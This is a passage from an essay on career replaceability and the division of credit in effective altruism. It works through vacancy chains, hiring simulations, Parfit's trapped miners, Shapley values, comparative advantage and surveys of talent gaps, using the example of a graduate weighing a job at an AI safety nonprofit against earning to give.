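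In the comments on Kuhn's post, someone who appears to be the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked how such a firm sets its threshold. If finance becomes more crowded, an extra trader earns the firm less, so the firm should slowly become pickier, and less picky when people leave finance. Later hiring decisions would then partly offset your decision, even at a firm that doesn't hire for a fixed number of posts.

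Economists can describe this with supply and demand. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability* asks how many more jobs of a given type come into being, on average, if one more person joins the pool of workers for them. An extra worker pushes wages down by a tiny amount. Employers respond by creating more jobs, and some other workers respond by leaving for different work. The result depends on which group responds more. In the simplest version of the model:

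extra jobs = *D* ÷ (*D* + *S*)

When wages fall by 1%, employers increase the number of jobs by *D* percent, and the number of willing workers shrinks by *S* percent. If *D* and *S* are equal, one more worker adds half a job. If *D* is three times *S*, one more worker adds three quarters of a job.

Hardly any measurements of *D* and *S* exist for particular industries, so 80,000 Hours could offer only rough guesses. Where the number of training places is fixed, as for British barristers, one more entrant adds close to zero jobs. In banking and consultancy, one more entrant probably adds fewer than 0.5 jobs, because people can easily move to other industries. In charities the figure is perhaps between 0.5 and 1, since people who strongly want to do charity work won't leave just because the pay is slightly lower. Supply and demand may be the wrong model for very specialised employers such as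 GiveWell, which had found it hard to find people who met its criteria. For these employers, one more suitable person probably means close to one more employee.

The safety nonprofit could be at either end of this range. If it has a grant for five researchers and fifty suitable people apply, it resembles the barristers' profession, and one more applicant adds no jobs until the grant grows. If the grant would pay for ten researchers but the nonprofit can find only five, our graduate adds a whole job by accepting. A young organisation could easily go from one situation to the other within a year.

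### How much better the first choice is

If someone else would take the post, it matters how well they would do it. For 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019), Rob Wiblin simulated random applicants in a spreadsheet to test whether the best two of several hundred would be about equally good, as you might expect.

Wiblin first supposed that ability follows a normal distribution, like height, where nobody is ten times taller than anyone else. The gap between the best two applicants then shrank quickly as more people applied and levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the best applicant was a modest setback. When he instead supposed that ability follows a log-normal distribution, more like income, where a few people are far ahead of the rest, the gap grew as more people applied. A larger pool contains more people who might be nearly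 as good as the winner, but it is also more likely to include someone exceptional, and in this example the second effect was stronger.

He concluded that the first choice can become less replaceable as a job gets more competitive. This is true of the absolute gap between the top two applicants, which is what an employer cares about, but not of the runner-up's output as a proportion of the winner's. Suppose the logarithm of ability has a standard deviation of 1. The runner-up then typically does about 58% as much as the winner with ten applicants, 70% with 100, and 75% with 1,000. The absolute gap still grows because both people are so much better. Our graduate's choice between working for the nonprofit and donating to it depended on the proportion, with a threshold of about 67%. So under this distribution she should take the job if she beat nine other people, but might do better to donate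 if she beat 99.

Wiblin wasn't sure which distribution is realistic. Some evidence suggested that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, though he suspected that research has a longer tail. He also pointed out that people who would be terrible at a job or are far too good for it don't usually apply, so real applicants may be more alike than his imaginary ones. Employers also make mistakes, and when he added errors to their assessments, the gap between the candidates they ranked first and second shrank.

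The number of people an employer is hiring also matters. One organisation told 80,000 Hours that it had many similarly good candidates, but it was trying to hire ten people at once. In the log-normal spreadsheet, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. The eleventh applicant would replace our graduate whichever of the ten she was, so the nonprofit would lose little if she was the tenth choice and far more if she was the first.

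Todd thinks the gaps are often large in practice. In Koehler, Todd and colleagues' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), a podcast conversation with Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, he said it wouldn't be crazy for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the next one, even after hundreds of people had applied. Replaceability would then halve your impact at worst. MacAskill's figure of nine lives out of ten would reduce it by 90%, so the two differ by a factor of five on how much of the impact is yours.

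Hiring managers disagree about this too. One wrote on the EA Forum that for some roles that year, the first choice was much better than the second. Another commenter there discussed survey data that put the gap at about a third of the value of the position. Taken literally, this means an employer would be as happy with its first choice working two thirds of the time as with its second choice working full time. The commenter found this hard to believe, especially for junior posts. The disagreement is hard to settle because employers never find out how well the people they rejected would have done, and some candidates who look far ahead in interviews turn out to be poor at the job.

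### Following the displaced candidates

In his 2012 thesis, Todd used the term "Simple Analysis" for a comparison with the runner-up alone. He argued that it was wrong because it leaves out the chain of displacements that follows. He called this chain the Iteration Effect, and economists and sociologists call it a vacancy chain. His Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effects of every step in the chain.

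Suppose there are three jobs in a field, A, B and C, and three people who could do them: you, Ben and Chloe. If you take job A, Ben takes B and Chloe takes C. If you don't, Ben takes A, Chloe takes B, and C stays empty. Suppose the work is worth the following number of points:

| Job | If you join | If you don't | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 (you) | 90 (Ben) | 10 |
| B | 80 (Ben) | 70 (Chloe) | 10 |
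| C | 30 (Chloe) | 0 (empty) | 30 |
| Total | 210 | 160 | 50 |

You add 50 points, because the field has one more person and somebody now does job C. If you compared yourself only with Ben, you would count just 10. Counting by person instead of by job also gives 50. You contribute 100, Ben contributes 10 less than he would have in job A, and Chloe contributes 40 less than she would have in job B.

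If Chloe leaves the field instead of taking job C, the total is 180, and you add only 20. That is still more than 10, since Ben does better work in job B than she would have.

You also have to subtract the good you would have done elsewhere. Suppose you would otherwise have earned to give, and your donations would have been worth 25 points. Then taking job A is better by 25 points if Chloe takes job C, and worse by 5 if she leaves. If you don't know what she will do, call the chance that she takes job C *p*. The expected value of your joining is

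20 + 30*p* − 25

which is positive if *p* is more than one in six. Notice that *p* is also the expected number of extra jobs in the field, so this is where the economic estimates are useful. If charities really add between 0.5 and 1 job for each extra worker, *p* is well above one in six. But if the number of posts depends on a fixed grant, it could be close to zero.

If your alternative is another charity job, the chain of replacements matters there too. If our graduate went to the safety nonprofit, someone else would probably do some of what she would have achieved at the lead charity, so subtracting all of it would be subtracting too much.

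In *Replaceability*, Christiano (2013) considered a chain of replacements that runs through the whole economy. Each move changes wages slightly, and nobody can predict the final result. He suggested assuming that the labour market uses people roughly efficiently with or without you. Your joining it then has much the same effect whichever job you take, because other workers change jobs in response. It is as if you were doing the most economically productive work that one more worker could do.

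The objection seems to leave no room for choosing an altruistic career. Christiano answered that people care about more than money when they choose jobs. If you accept lower pay to do something useful, you slightly change what the workforce as a whole is willing to work for, and therefore which jobs get done. He thought this analysis would not hold if your values were so unusual that nobody else would consider the job. He was also unsure whether the later steps of his argument were reasonable, and hoped that people who knew more economics would look at them.

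His argument works best for large labour markets where wages adjust and many people are undecided between similar jobs. It is less convincing for a field of perhaps a few thousand people, many of whom depend on grants and work in the field because they are worried about AI. In such a small field, though, the chain may be short enough to follow for a step or two.

Koehler and colleagues discuss how far the chain can compensate for replaceability. Todd claimed that the two balance out, because you either do a job that nobody else would have done or free up the person who would have done it to do something else, and some good gets done either way. Koehler asked what would happen if there were only a hundred opportunities for great work and you took the hundredth. The person you displaced would be free but would have nothing comparable to do. Todd agreed that this would make you more replaceable.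 He added that the displaced person could still earn to give, which puts a lower limit on the value of what you free them up to do, though he accepted that this limit might be much lower than the value of the job.

I think Koehler's case is the important one for AI safety.

When many able applicants compete for few funded posts, most chains of displacement end with someone leaving the field, and that person then contributes whatever they can outside it.

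### Comparing yourself with the last person in

An EA Forum contributor suggested a shortcut for cases like that. If there are more people than jobs, everyone below you moves down a place when you join, and the person at the bottom drops out. So you could ignore the moves in between and compare yourself with the person who would only just get into the field without you. Baseball analysts do something similar when they estimate how many more games a team wins with a given player than with the substitute it would otherwise call up.

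In the contributor's hockey example, a team can sign a star left winger or an equally good right winger. Signing the left winger may help more, because the team would get rid of its weakest player, a left winger who is a liability, whereas its worst right winger is pretty good. The right winger looks like the bigger improvement when compared with the team's best current players, since its best left winger is already nearly a star and its best right winger is middling.

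To test the shortcut, the contributor simulated choices between two fields using four ways of counting impact:

- the naive view counts everything you do in the job
- the single comparison view subtracts what the runner-up would have done
- the replacement view subtracts what the last person into the field would have done
- the "God view" compares everyone's total output with you in the job and without you

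In each simulated field, people varied in talent, and jobs varied in how much they let a person achieve with that talent. Both followed log-normal distributions. The most talented people got the best jobs, and people without a job achieved nothing. The contributor then picked one employed person from each field at random, treated the two as one person with two possible careers, and recorded which field each view favoured. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 runs in which each view favoured field A.

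| Scenario | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | God view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both fields have 1,000 people and 100 jobs | 49.9 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| The same, but people in A are more talented | 69.6 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs; B has 100 people and 10 jobs | 50.7 | 26.0 | 53.4 | 49.4 |
| A has 1,000 people and 100 jobs; B has 200 people and 100 jobs | 67.9 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 56.5 |

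The naive view favoured field A too often in the second and fourth scenarios. In both, the people who get jobs in A are better, but so are the people they push out, which the naive view leaves out. The single comparison view did badly in the third scenario, where it favoured the smaller field 74% of the time, while the God view was almost evenly split. In a small field, the next-best person tends to be further behind you, so you look harder to replace. But if that person only moves down a place, the gap doesn't matter much. Someone who prefers AI safety because it is small could be making this mistake, whatever their other reasons for joining.

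The replacement view's percentages stayed close to the God view's throughout, but they don't show how often the two views led to the same choice in a given run. Two views could each lead to field A in half the runs and still differ in many of them. Every scenario also has more people than jobs, so no job stays empty and the first of Todd's three replies never applies.

The contributor warned that the code might contain bugs and that it's often unclear which field to look in for the last person hired. They gave only a 15% chance that people would have noticeably more impact if they used the replacement view, and a 20% chance that the naive and single comparison views lead people to substantially and avoidably wrong career decisions at least 10% of the time.

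### When the other applicants share your values

Your impact depends on where the people you displace go, and that depends partly on what they want. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* covers jobs in charities and uncontroversial parts of government, where the runner-up probably has the same aims as you. If she got the job, she would work on much the same things, so you can't assume that only you would choose the most useful projects. But if you take the job, she will look for something else useful to do.

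The post's example is a software developer who joins Charity A. The runner-up, who is almost as good, goes to Charity B, which would otherwise have hired someone less skilled. That person goes to Charity C and replaces someone who wasn't really qualified. All three charities end up with better developers, even though the first two candidates differed little in skill.

If the runner-up doesn't share your values, taking the job might not free anyone up to work on safety. An engineer who wanted the safety post mainly because it was interesting might go back to ordinary software. But you might choose better research questions than he would have. Todd told Koehler and colleagues that people who really care about making AI safe can probably pick much more effective topics than people who are just intellectually interested. He made a similar point about journalists, who can sometimes write about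 important subjects that their replacements would have ignored.

A small difference in skill can also matter more than it seems. If you raise $1 million as a fundraiser and the runner-up for your job would have raised $800,000, you add $200,000. But if a new donor gives $1 million after talking to you and would have given nothing after talking to the runner-up, you add the whole million. You can add even more by doing a job that nobody else can or will do. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* mentions people who already had security clearance when covid-19 arrived and there was no time for normal hiring, as well as unpleasant jobs that few people want. It warns that these unpleasant jobs can damage your health and make you less effective for the rest of your career.

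In the comments, one reader said that you can have a large impact by freeing up your colleagues, and gave the example of a lawyer who saves them four years of full-time work every year. The reply was that this doesn't count if someone else would have done the job equally well. The two positions are compatible, because freeing up colleagues makes a job more valuable without making the person who does it harder to replace. If the runner-up for the lawyer's job would have saved the same colleagues three years of work each year, the lawyer adds one year, plus whatever good the runner-up does in the job she takes instead.

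### What an applicant can find out

Our graduate doesn't need to work any of this out before applying. She displaces someone only if the nonprofit prefers her, so a long list of applicants is a reason to expect rejection, but not a reason to think she would be useless if hired. The main thing she gives up by applying is her time.

Once she has the offer, she can ask the nonprofit what it would do if she declined, as 80,000 Hours suggests. It might hire the runner-up, advertise again or leave the post empty. She can also ask how far behind the runner-up is, how many people the nonprofit is hiring, and whether the other finalists already have offers elsewhere in the field. To compare the job with earning to give, she could ask whether the nonprofit would rather have her, or the runner-up and a $50,000 donation each year.

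The nonprofit may exaggerate because it wants her to say yes, and it can't be sure how good the runner-up would be. Its past hiring is probably better evidence. If it has left similar posts empty after its first choice declined, she has good reason to think it might do so again. Kuhn is right that outsiders see little of how employers make these decisions, but someone with an offer can see more than most.

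Todd thinks she should spend more of her time on other questions. He told Koehler and colleagues that replaceability might halve her impact, but that her uncertainty about how good the organisation is, how well the job suits her and what skills she would gain is probably much larger than that. This is reasonable advice for choosing between causes that might differ by a factor of 25, but it is less helpful when the options are close. For example, she may be deciding whether to work for the safety nonprofit or give it money. She then has a reason to take the job if the runner-up is half as good as she is, and a reason to let the runner-up have it if they are nearly as good and would otherwise leave the field.

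## Dividing credit when several people were needed

Our graduate's impact depends on whose help she needs as well as on who would replace her. Suppose she makes an important discovery at the safety nonprofit. A donor paid for her post, a careers adviser persuaded her to apply, and a training programme taught her to do the research. If the discovery required all four, each can claim all of it as their counterfactual impact. Some effective altruists conclude that individual counterfactuals mislead people who act together, and that such people should divide the credit instead.

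### Parfit's trapped miners

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued against dividing credit long before effective altruism existed. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", he imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform.

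On what Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view, the good you do is your share of the joint result. If all five of you go to the platform, you each save the equivalent of twenty miners. That is more than the ten people you could save instead, so on this view you should go to the platform. But then those ten people die, even though the other four would have saved the miners without you.

In a second case there is no fifth person, so the miners die unless all four of you go. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is twenty-five, so on the share-of-the-total view you should leave. If you do, fifty more people die than if you had stayed.

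Parfit tries to repair the view by adjusting your share for how your joining a group changes the other members' shares. You subtract whatever they lose and add whatever they gain. In the first case your share is twenty, but you reduce four other people's shares by five each, which leaves zero. In the second, your share is twenty-five and you raise three other people's shares by twenty-five each, which makes a hundred. Both answers are now right, but the credit is no longer divided, since each of the four rescuers in the second case counts as saving all hundred miners. Parfit doesn't think this is a problem, because each of them does save a hundred people with the others' help.

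Parfit replaces the share-of-the-total view with the view that the act that benefits people most is the one that results in the greatest total benefit to people. This is equivalent to counterfactual impact, and he accepts its implication about replaceability: if someone else will certainly save one man's life when you don't, and only you can save another man's arm, you should save the arm.

*Reasons and Persons* also argues that considering only individual counterfactuals can mislead. Parfit imagines two people who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither makes any difference, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to say that neither does wrong. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, or right because it belongs to a set that together do good. He adds that two people can each do the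 best they can, given what the other is doing, and still end up with a worse result than they could have reached together. In that case, he thinks each has acted rightly but the two together have acted wrongly.

### Four claims to the same result

Suppose the graduate's discovery is worth 100 units of good, and that the donor, the adviser, the training programme and the graduate were all necessary for it. Each then has a counterfactual impact of 100, and these impacts add up to 400. Suppose also that each gave up time or money that would have done 40 units of good elsewhere. Giving up 40 to gain 100 seems well worth it to each of them, but together they gave up 160 to gain the same 100.

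In *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), Joey Savoie warned that effective altruist organisations could make this mistake. He imagined a donor who hears about effective altruism from one group, signs the pledges of two others and gives $1,000 through a fourth. If each group spent $500 to win the donor over, each can report raising $2 for every $1 it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

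Savoie thought the same could happen with talent, and gave an example from his own work. Charity Science had helped two people start a charity called Fortify Health. The founders could take full credit, but they also thought the charity wouldn't exist without Charity Science, and the early donors had a claim too. Savoie had no complete solution. He suggested that organisations publish how they calculate their impact and agree on a common method, and that independent evaluators check the results, though he expected the last step to be the hardest.

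Savoie compared the problem to one at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate teams estimated the deaths from each disease. In one country, the estimates for the four biggest causes of death added up to more than the total number of deaths. The comparison is slightly misleading because mortality statistics assign each death to one underlying cause, so a total above 100% means that at least one estimate is wrong. A donation can have several necessary causes, so claims of credit for it can add up to 400% and all be true.

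A commenter on Savoie's post made this reply using the example of a donor called Darren. Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, persuades him to give $1 million. If either Darren or Giving What We Can hadn't existed, charities would have received $1 million less. If neither had existed, the loss would still have been $1 million, not $2 million. These are answers to three different questions, so the losses from removing each one alone need not add up to the loss from removing both. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a more recent post on the Bentham's Bulldog blog, gives the example of a debate that you win by two votes to one. You and both of the judges who voted for you are each counterfactually responsible for your victory.

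Savoie could accept all of this. His practical worry is that someone who funds all four groups because of their reports will spend $2,000 to raise $1,000, even if every report is true.

### The Shapley value

The best-known proposal for dividing the credit is the Shapley value, from game theory. In *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*, Sempere (2019) argued that effective altruists should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further, calling the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

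To calculate it, imagine the people joining the project one at a time, and note how much each of them adds at the moment of joining. Do this for every possible order and take each person's average. In symbols, for a project with *n* people, person *i* gets

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* with *i*) − *v*(*P*)]

where the sum runs over all *n*! orders, *P* is the set of people who join before *i* in a given order, and *v* is the value that a set of people can produce without the rest.

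Four people can join in 24 orders. If all four are necessary, the first three to join add nothing and the last adds 100. Each person is last in 6 of the 24 orders, so each gets 100 × 6/24 = 25.

Now suppose the graduate needed either the adviser or the training programme, but not both. The donor completes the team whenever she joins after the graduate and at least one of the other two, which happens in 10 of the 24 orders. By the same reasoning, the graduate also completes it in 10 orders. The adviser completes the team only by joining third, after the donor and the graduate but before the programme, which happens in 2 orders.

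| | Counterfactual, all four necessary | Shapley, all four necessary | Counterfactual, adviser or programme enough | Shapley, adviser or programme enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | 100 | 25 | 100 | 41.7 |
| Adviser | 100 | 25 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Programme | 100 | 25 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Graduate | 100 | 25 | 100 | 41.7 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The Shapley values add up to the value of the result. People who contribute in the same way get the same amount, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and your shares in two separate projects can be added together. No other way of dividing the credit has all four of these properties.

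Sempere illustrates the opposite problem to Savoie's with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz both invented it, so the world would still have had it if either hadn't existed, and each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Each has a Shapley value of half the total, which seems a much more sensible description of what they did.

Sempere also applied the Shapley value to hiring. Suppose an organisation has a post in which anyone qualified would produce 100 units of good, and seven qualified people apply who would otherwise do nothing useful. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero. The organisation's Shapley value is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the right figures for six applicants.) With only one qualified applicant, the organisation and the applicant get 50 each. So an applicant matters much more on either measure when suitable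 people are scarce, and most of the credit goes to whoever created the post when there are many.

### Whether to join when others already have

A fair way to divide credit can be a poor way to decide what to do next. Parfit's miners are a counterexample to Sempere's claim that people will do the most good in total if everyone chooses the projects where their Shapley value per dollar is highest. In the first case, five equally useful rescuers have Shapley values of twenty each, and in the second, four necessary rescuers have twenty-five each. The share-of-the-total view gives the same numbers, so rescuers who compare them with the ten or fifty people they could save elsewhere will make the same two mistakes.

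Sempere's own main example has a similar problem. Twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or work alone on projects worth 10 each, for a total of 200. He says that people who maximise their counterfactual impact will all choose the joint project, because each has a counterfactual impact of 100 there and only 10 alone. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is 5, so people who maximise their Shapley value will work alone and do twice as much good in total.

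But a person has a counterfactual impact of 100 in the joint project only if all nineteen others take part. If she expects even one of them to stay out, she should work alone, because joining would add nothing. Counterfactual reasoning is therefore as consistent with everyone working alone as with everyone joining. Parfit described this situation, in which each person does the best thing given what the rest are doing and they still miss the best result. To avoid it, they need to talk to each other before they start. If nineteen people have already joined and can't back out, the twentieth should join too, because she would add 100 there and only 10 alone. If she goes by her Shapley value of 5, she will work alone and waste everyone else's effort.

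The same thing happens in the graduate's case. The table shows whether going ahead is worthwhile, depending on how many of the four have already given up their 40. What they have given up is gone either way, so only what the others would still have to give up counts against going ahead.

| Already paid | Cost still to pay | Net gain from going ahead | Counterfactual of 100 against a cost of 40 | Shapley value of 25 against a cost of 40 |
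| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 160 | −60 | Join | Don't join |
| One person | 120 | −20 | Join | Don't join |
| Two people | 80 | +20 | Join | Don't join |
| Three people | 40 | +60 | Join | Don't join |

The individual counterfactual is wrong in the first two rows, and the Shapley value is wrong in the last two. By the time our graduate has the job offer, her situation matches the third or fourth row, because the adviser has already advised her and the programme has trained her. If she declines, the donor may still be able to spend the money on something else. Even then, she and the donor would together do 80 units of good elsewhere, compared with 100 if she accepts, so she should accept even though other people will also claim credit for her discovery.

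The adviser should worry about double counting, because the adviser acts first. An adviser who compares 100 with 40 will set off a series of decisions in which four people give up 160 units of good to produce 100. Proper counterfactual reasoning avoids this mistake. Persuading the graduate also causes the other three to give up 120, so the adviser's full counterfactual impact is 100 − 120 − 40 = −60. Parfit's principle already requires this calculation, since it compares all the benefits and losses that follow from each choice, including those that other people help to cause.

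You can also make the Shapley value work here by leaving out anyone who has already paid. Each person's share is then 33 when three people are left to decide, which is less than their cost of 40, and rises to 50 when two are left, which is enough to cover it. This gives the right answer in every row, but only because everyone's costs are equal. If the last two people faced costs of 60 and 10, going ahead would gain them 100 for a combined cost of 70, but the person facing the cost of 60 would refuse because their share would be only 50.

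This repair also shows how much the Shapley value depends on who counts as a player. In Sempere's example, a small Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its ten million people, and a charity raises this to 35% by spending $100,000 on reminders. If the government is one player, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government is really ten organisations that are all necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each, even though its work is the same. Our graduate could likewise add her university, her mentor and the nonprofit's founders to her list, and her share would fall each time.

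### Treating a group as one decision-maker

80,000 Hours' guide to coordination, *Doing good together*, illustrates the double-counting problem with an example in which GiveWell does research and The Life You Can Save promotes it. Together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone, but each needs $6 to operate. If GiveWell has already done the research and would have done it anyway, a donor should be willing to pay up to $10 for the promotion. If each organisation's plans depend on the other's, 80,000 Hours recommends treating them as a single organisation that spends $12 to raise $10, and funding neither.

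But adding up everyone's spending can make a project look worse than it is. If one of the organisations would otherwise have wasted its $6, drawing it into the project costs the world less than $6, and a donor who counts the full amount will miss a good opportunity. 80,000 Hours also doubts that double counting does much harm in practice, partly because another group would often have done some of the work anyway, or done it later.

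Treating the two organisations as one also leaves open how to divide the money between them. 80,000 Hours considers several methods and isn't satisfied with any of them. If the organisations split the $10 equally, The Life You Can Save could raise its share from $5 to $6.66 by dividing itself into two necessary teams. If they split it in proportion to costs, the more wasteful organisation gets more. If they bargain, the one that can more easily walk away gets more. 80,000 Hours also lists the Shapley value, which it hasn't yet evaluated, but this method divides the money equally among necessary teams and so has the same weakness as an equal split between organisations. For now, 80,000 Hours suggests judging how hard each contribution would have been to replicate, and admits that this might just be counterfactual reasoning again.

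In *Doing good together* (a different work from the guide of the same title), the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the claim that effective altruists have to think of groups as agents in their own right. She accepts the separate claim that some of the best ways of doing good require people to coordinate deliberately. The twenty people in Sempere's example can see that 200 is more than 100 without a theory of group agency, but each of them needs to know what the others will do.

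### Choosing jobs by comparative advantage

80,000 Hours thinks people with shared aims should apply the same idea to careers. In *The value of coordination* (2016), it argued that taking everyone else's behaviour as fixed worked quite well when effective altruism was small, but works less well in a community of thousands who respond to one another. It proposed instead listing the best opportunities open to the whole community, working out who should ideally take each one, and then doing whatever moves the community closest to that arrangement.

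This can mean taking a job that you are worse at. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, Carlie would have an impact of 2 as a researcher and 7 in outreach, while Dave would have 1 and 4. If there is room for both of them in outreach, both should do it. If there is only one useful post of each kind, Carlie should do outreach and Dave should do research, for a total of 8, compared with 6 the other way round. Research is Dave's comparative advantage, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would do more good in outreach, because he gives up only 3 units by moving to research and she would give up 5.

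In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and someone called Matt were each deciding whether to run it or earn to give. They compared the two ways of dividing the roles and concluded that Todd would be better at running the organisation and Matt could earn more. So Todd became chief executive, even though earning to give might have looked like the better choice if he had considered only his own options.

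A doctor who thinks AI is a bigger risk than pandemics may still have good reason not to retrain in machine learning, because the existential-risk community also needs people who understand biology and she is already well placed to be one of them. Greg Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of catastrophic biological risks, studied medicine and chose to work on those risks partly for this reason. 80,000 Hours roughly guesses that even if everyone agreed on the most pressing problem, only about 40% of the community should work on it, with the rest spread over other problems and research into priorities. It warns that its figures could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

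Our graduate can use comparative advantage to choose between the safety nonprofit and the lead charity if she knows something about the runner-up. Suppose that she and the runner-up both care about the two causes, and that they agree on these values:

| | Safety post | Lead post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate | 100 | 60 |
| Runner-up | 90 | 20 |

If she looks only at her own row, she will take the safety post. The runner-up will then go to the lead charity, and they will do 120 units of good between them. If they swap, they will do 150. She is better than the runner-up at both jobs, but her advantage is much greater at the lead charity.

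A full counterfactual comparison, which follows the vacancy chain as far as the runner-up's next job, also favours the lead post by 30, so she can reach this conclusion without the idea of a community. The main difference is that on her own she has to guess where the runner-up will go, while people who coordinate, or the hiring managers, can ask each other and agree on the better arrangement.

The Shapley value is of little use for this decision, because the two could calculate it only after working out that they should swap. Either of them would take the safety post if the other were unavailable, so the graduate adds 100 units if she is counted first and 150 − 90 = 60 if she is counted second. Her Shapley value is the average, 80, and the runner-up's is 70. That might be a fair way to share the credit for their 150 units.

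The best choice depends partly on how the runner-up responds. If he has already accepted a job in another field, and nobody else suitable would take either post, the graduate should go to the safety nonprofit, because 100 is more than 60. She should also go there if he refuses to consider the safety post. If she thinks safety research is worth ten times as much as the table says, the swap looks bad to her, because it would lower the value of the safety work from 1,000 to 900 and add only 40 units at the lead charity.

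80,000 Hours describes its article on comparative advantage as research notes and says it is very unsure of many of the findings. The article recommends starting with the job where you would do the most good on your own, and adjusting only if you have evidence about the other people involved. That evidence is easiest to get in a small team, where everyone knows what the others could do. 80,000 Hours also suspects that comparative advantage matters less in large populations, where adding one person to a role hardly changes the value of adding the next. If so, the graduate has more reason to ask about the other candidates in a field of a few hundred people than in a field of ten thousand.

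## The case for recruiting by saying that talent is scarce

How much our graduate adds by taking the safety job depends on how hard she would be to replace. Recruiters tell her she would be very hard to replace, because the field is short of people like her. In the strongest version of their argument, funders have more money for reducing existential risk than good people to give it to. The people they lack combine rare skills with real concern about the problem, so higher salaries won't produce many more of them. Some of these people have never considered the field, and others assume they wouldn't be good enough. To find them, recruiters have to tell many capable people that the field may need them, even though most won't fit.

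### Talent gaps and funding gaps

Todd made the first part of this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). Many effective altruists then saw doing good mainly as finding charities that needed money and donating to them. Todd considered this one of the movement's more serious mistakes, and thought they had found funding gaps because they had looked for them. For example, a forum post had argued that 50–80% of effective altruists should earn to give, largely because the Against Malaria Foundation needs only a couple of staff but can spend millions of dollars. But GiveWell had picked that charity because it could use so much money. If you started from GiveWell, which had enough money and wanted more staff, you would conclude that most people should apply for jobs.

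Todd defines a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. Suppose our graduate's salary would be $100,000. The nonprofit is short of people like her if it would gain as much from hiring her as from a $400,000 donation, but not if it would gain only as much as from a $110,000 donation.

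AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but didn't think there were enough good researchers. The skills take years to learn and few people were interested, so he didn't expect higher salaries to help much.

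In a footnote, Todd suggested why this kind of shortage might last. A donor can check fairly easily whether a charity has handed out malaria nets, but not whether a researcher has had a useful year. A researcher who doesn't care about existential risk may work on something else that interests him, and the donor may never find out. So donors prefer to fund people who share their aims, and once all those people have funding, more money achieves much less. Todd called this argument especially uncertain, but it is probably the recruiters' best answer to anyone who asks why the field doesn't pay more, because higher pay would attract more applicants without making it easier to tell which of them care about existential risk.

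Todd also forecast that the shortage would get worse. He expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold within a couple of years. He thought Open Philanthropy, which might eventually give away $8 billion, would increase its giving from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He knew of nothing that would increase the number of suitable workers as quickly. But he acknowledged that campaigns against factory farming had plenty of keen volunteers and too little money to hire them. He also acknowledged that talent gaps are harder to rally people around than funding gaps, because only people with the right skills can help to fill them.

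### What employers said a hire was worth

Todd suggested measuring the two shortages by asking leaders how they would trade donations against hires. 80,000 Hours ran its first survey in August 2016, and its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) reported that ten of the 16 organisations wanted generalist researchers. 80,000 Hours then asked leaders more detailed questions for its *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

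| | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People surveyed | 38 | 37 |
| Shortage of talent (average, 0–4) | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Shortage of funding (average, 0–4) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Value of a senior hire (median) | $1 million | $3 million |
| Value of a junior hire (median) | $250,000 | $450,000 |

For the dollar figures, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire and estimate how much money they would need today to make up for that person doing no work, for them or anyone else, for three years.

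Over three years in the software job, our graduate would donate $150,000. The median answer for a junior hire in 2018 was three times that, so the typical organisation would apparently rather have her than her donations. But a tenth of the answers were $60,000 or less, and those employers should prefer the money.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked how much more good each organisation would do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice the pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. The average answers, weighted by organisation size, were 28% more with the funding and 49% more with the applicants. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) reports a later survey of the same kind. According to *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, by the blogger agent18, organisations rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of funding at 1. The organisers of the 2019 survey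 acknowledged in the comments that the event leaned towards people focused on the far future and that attendees didn't represent effective altruists in general.

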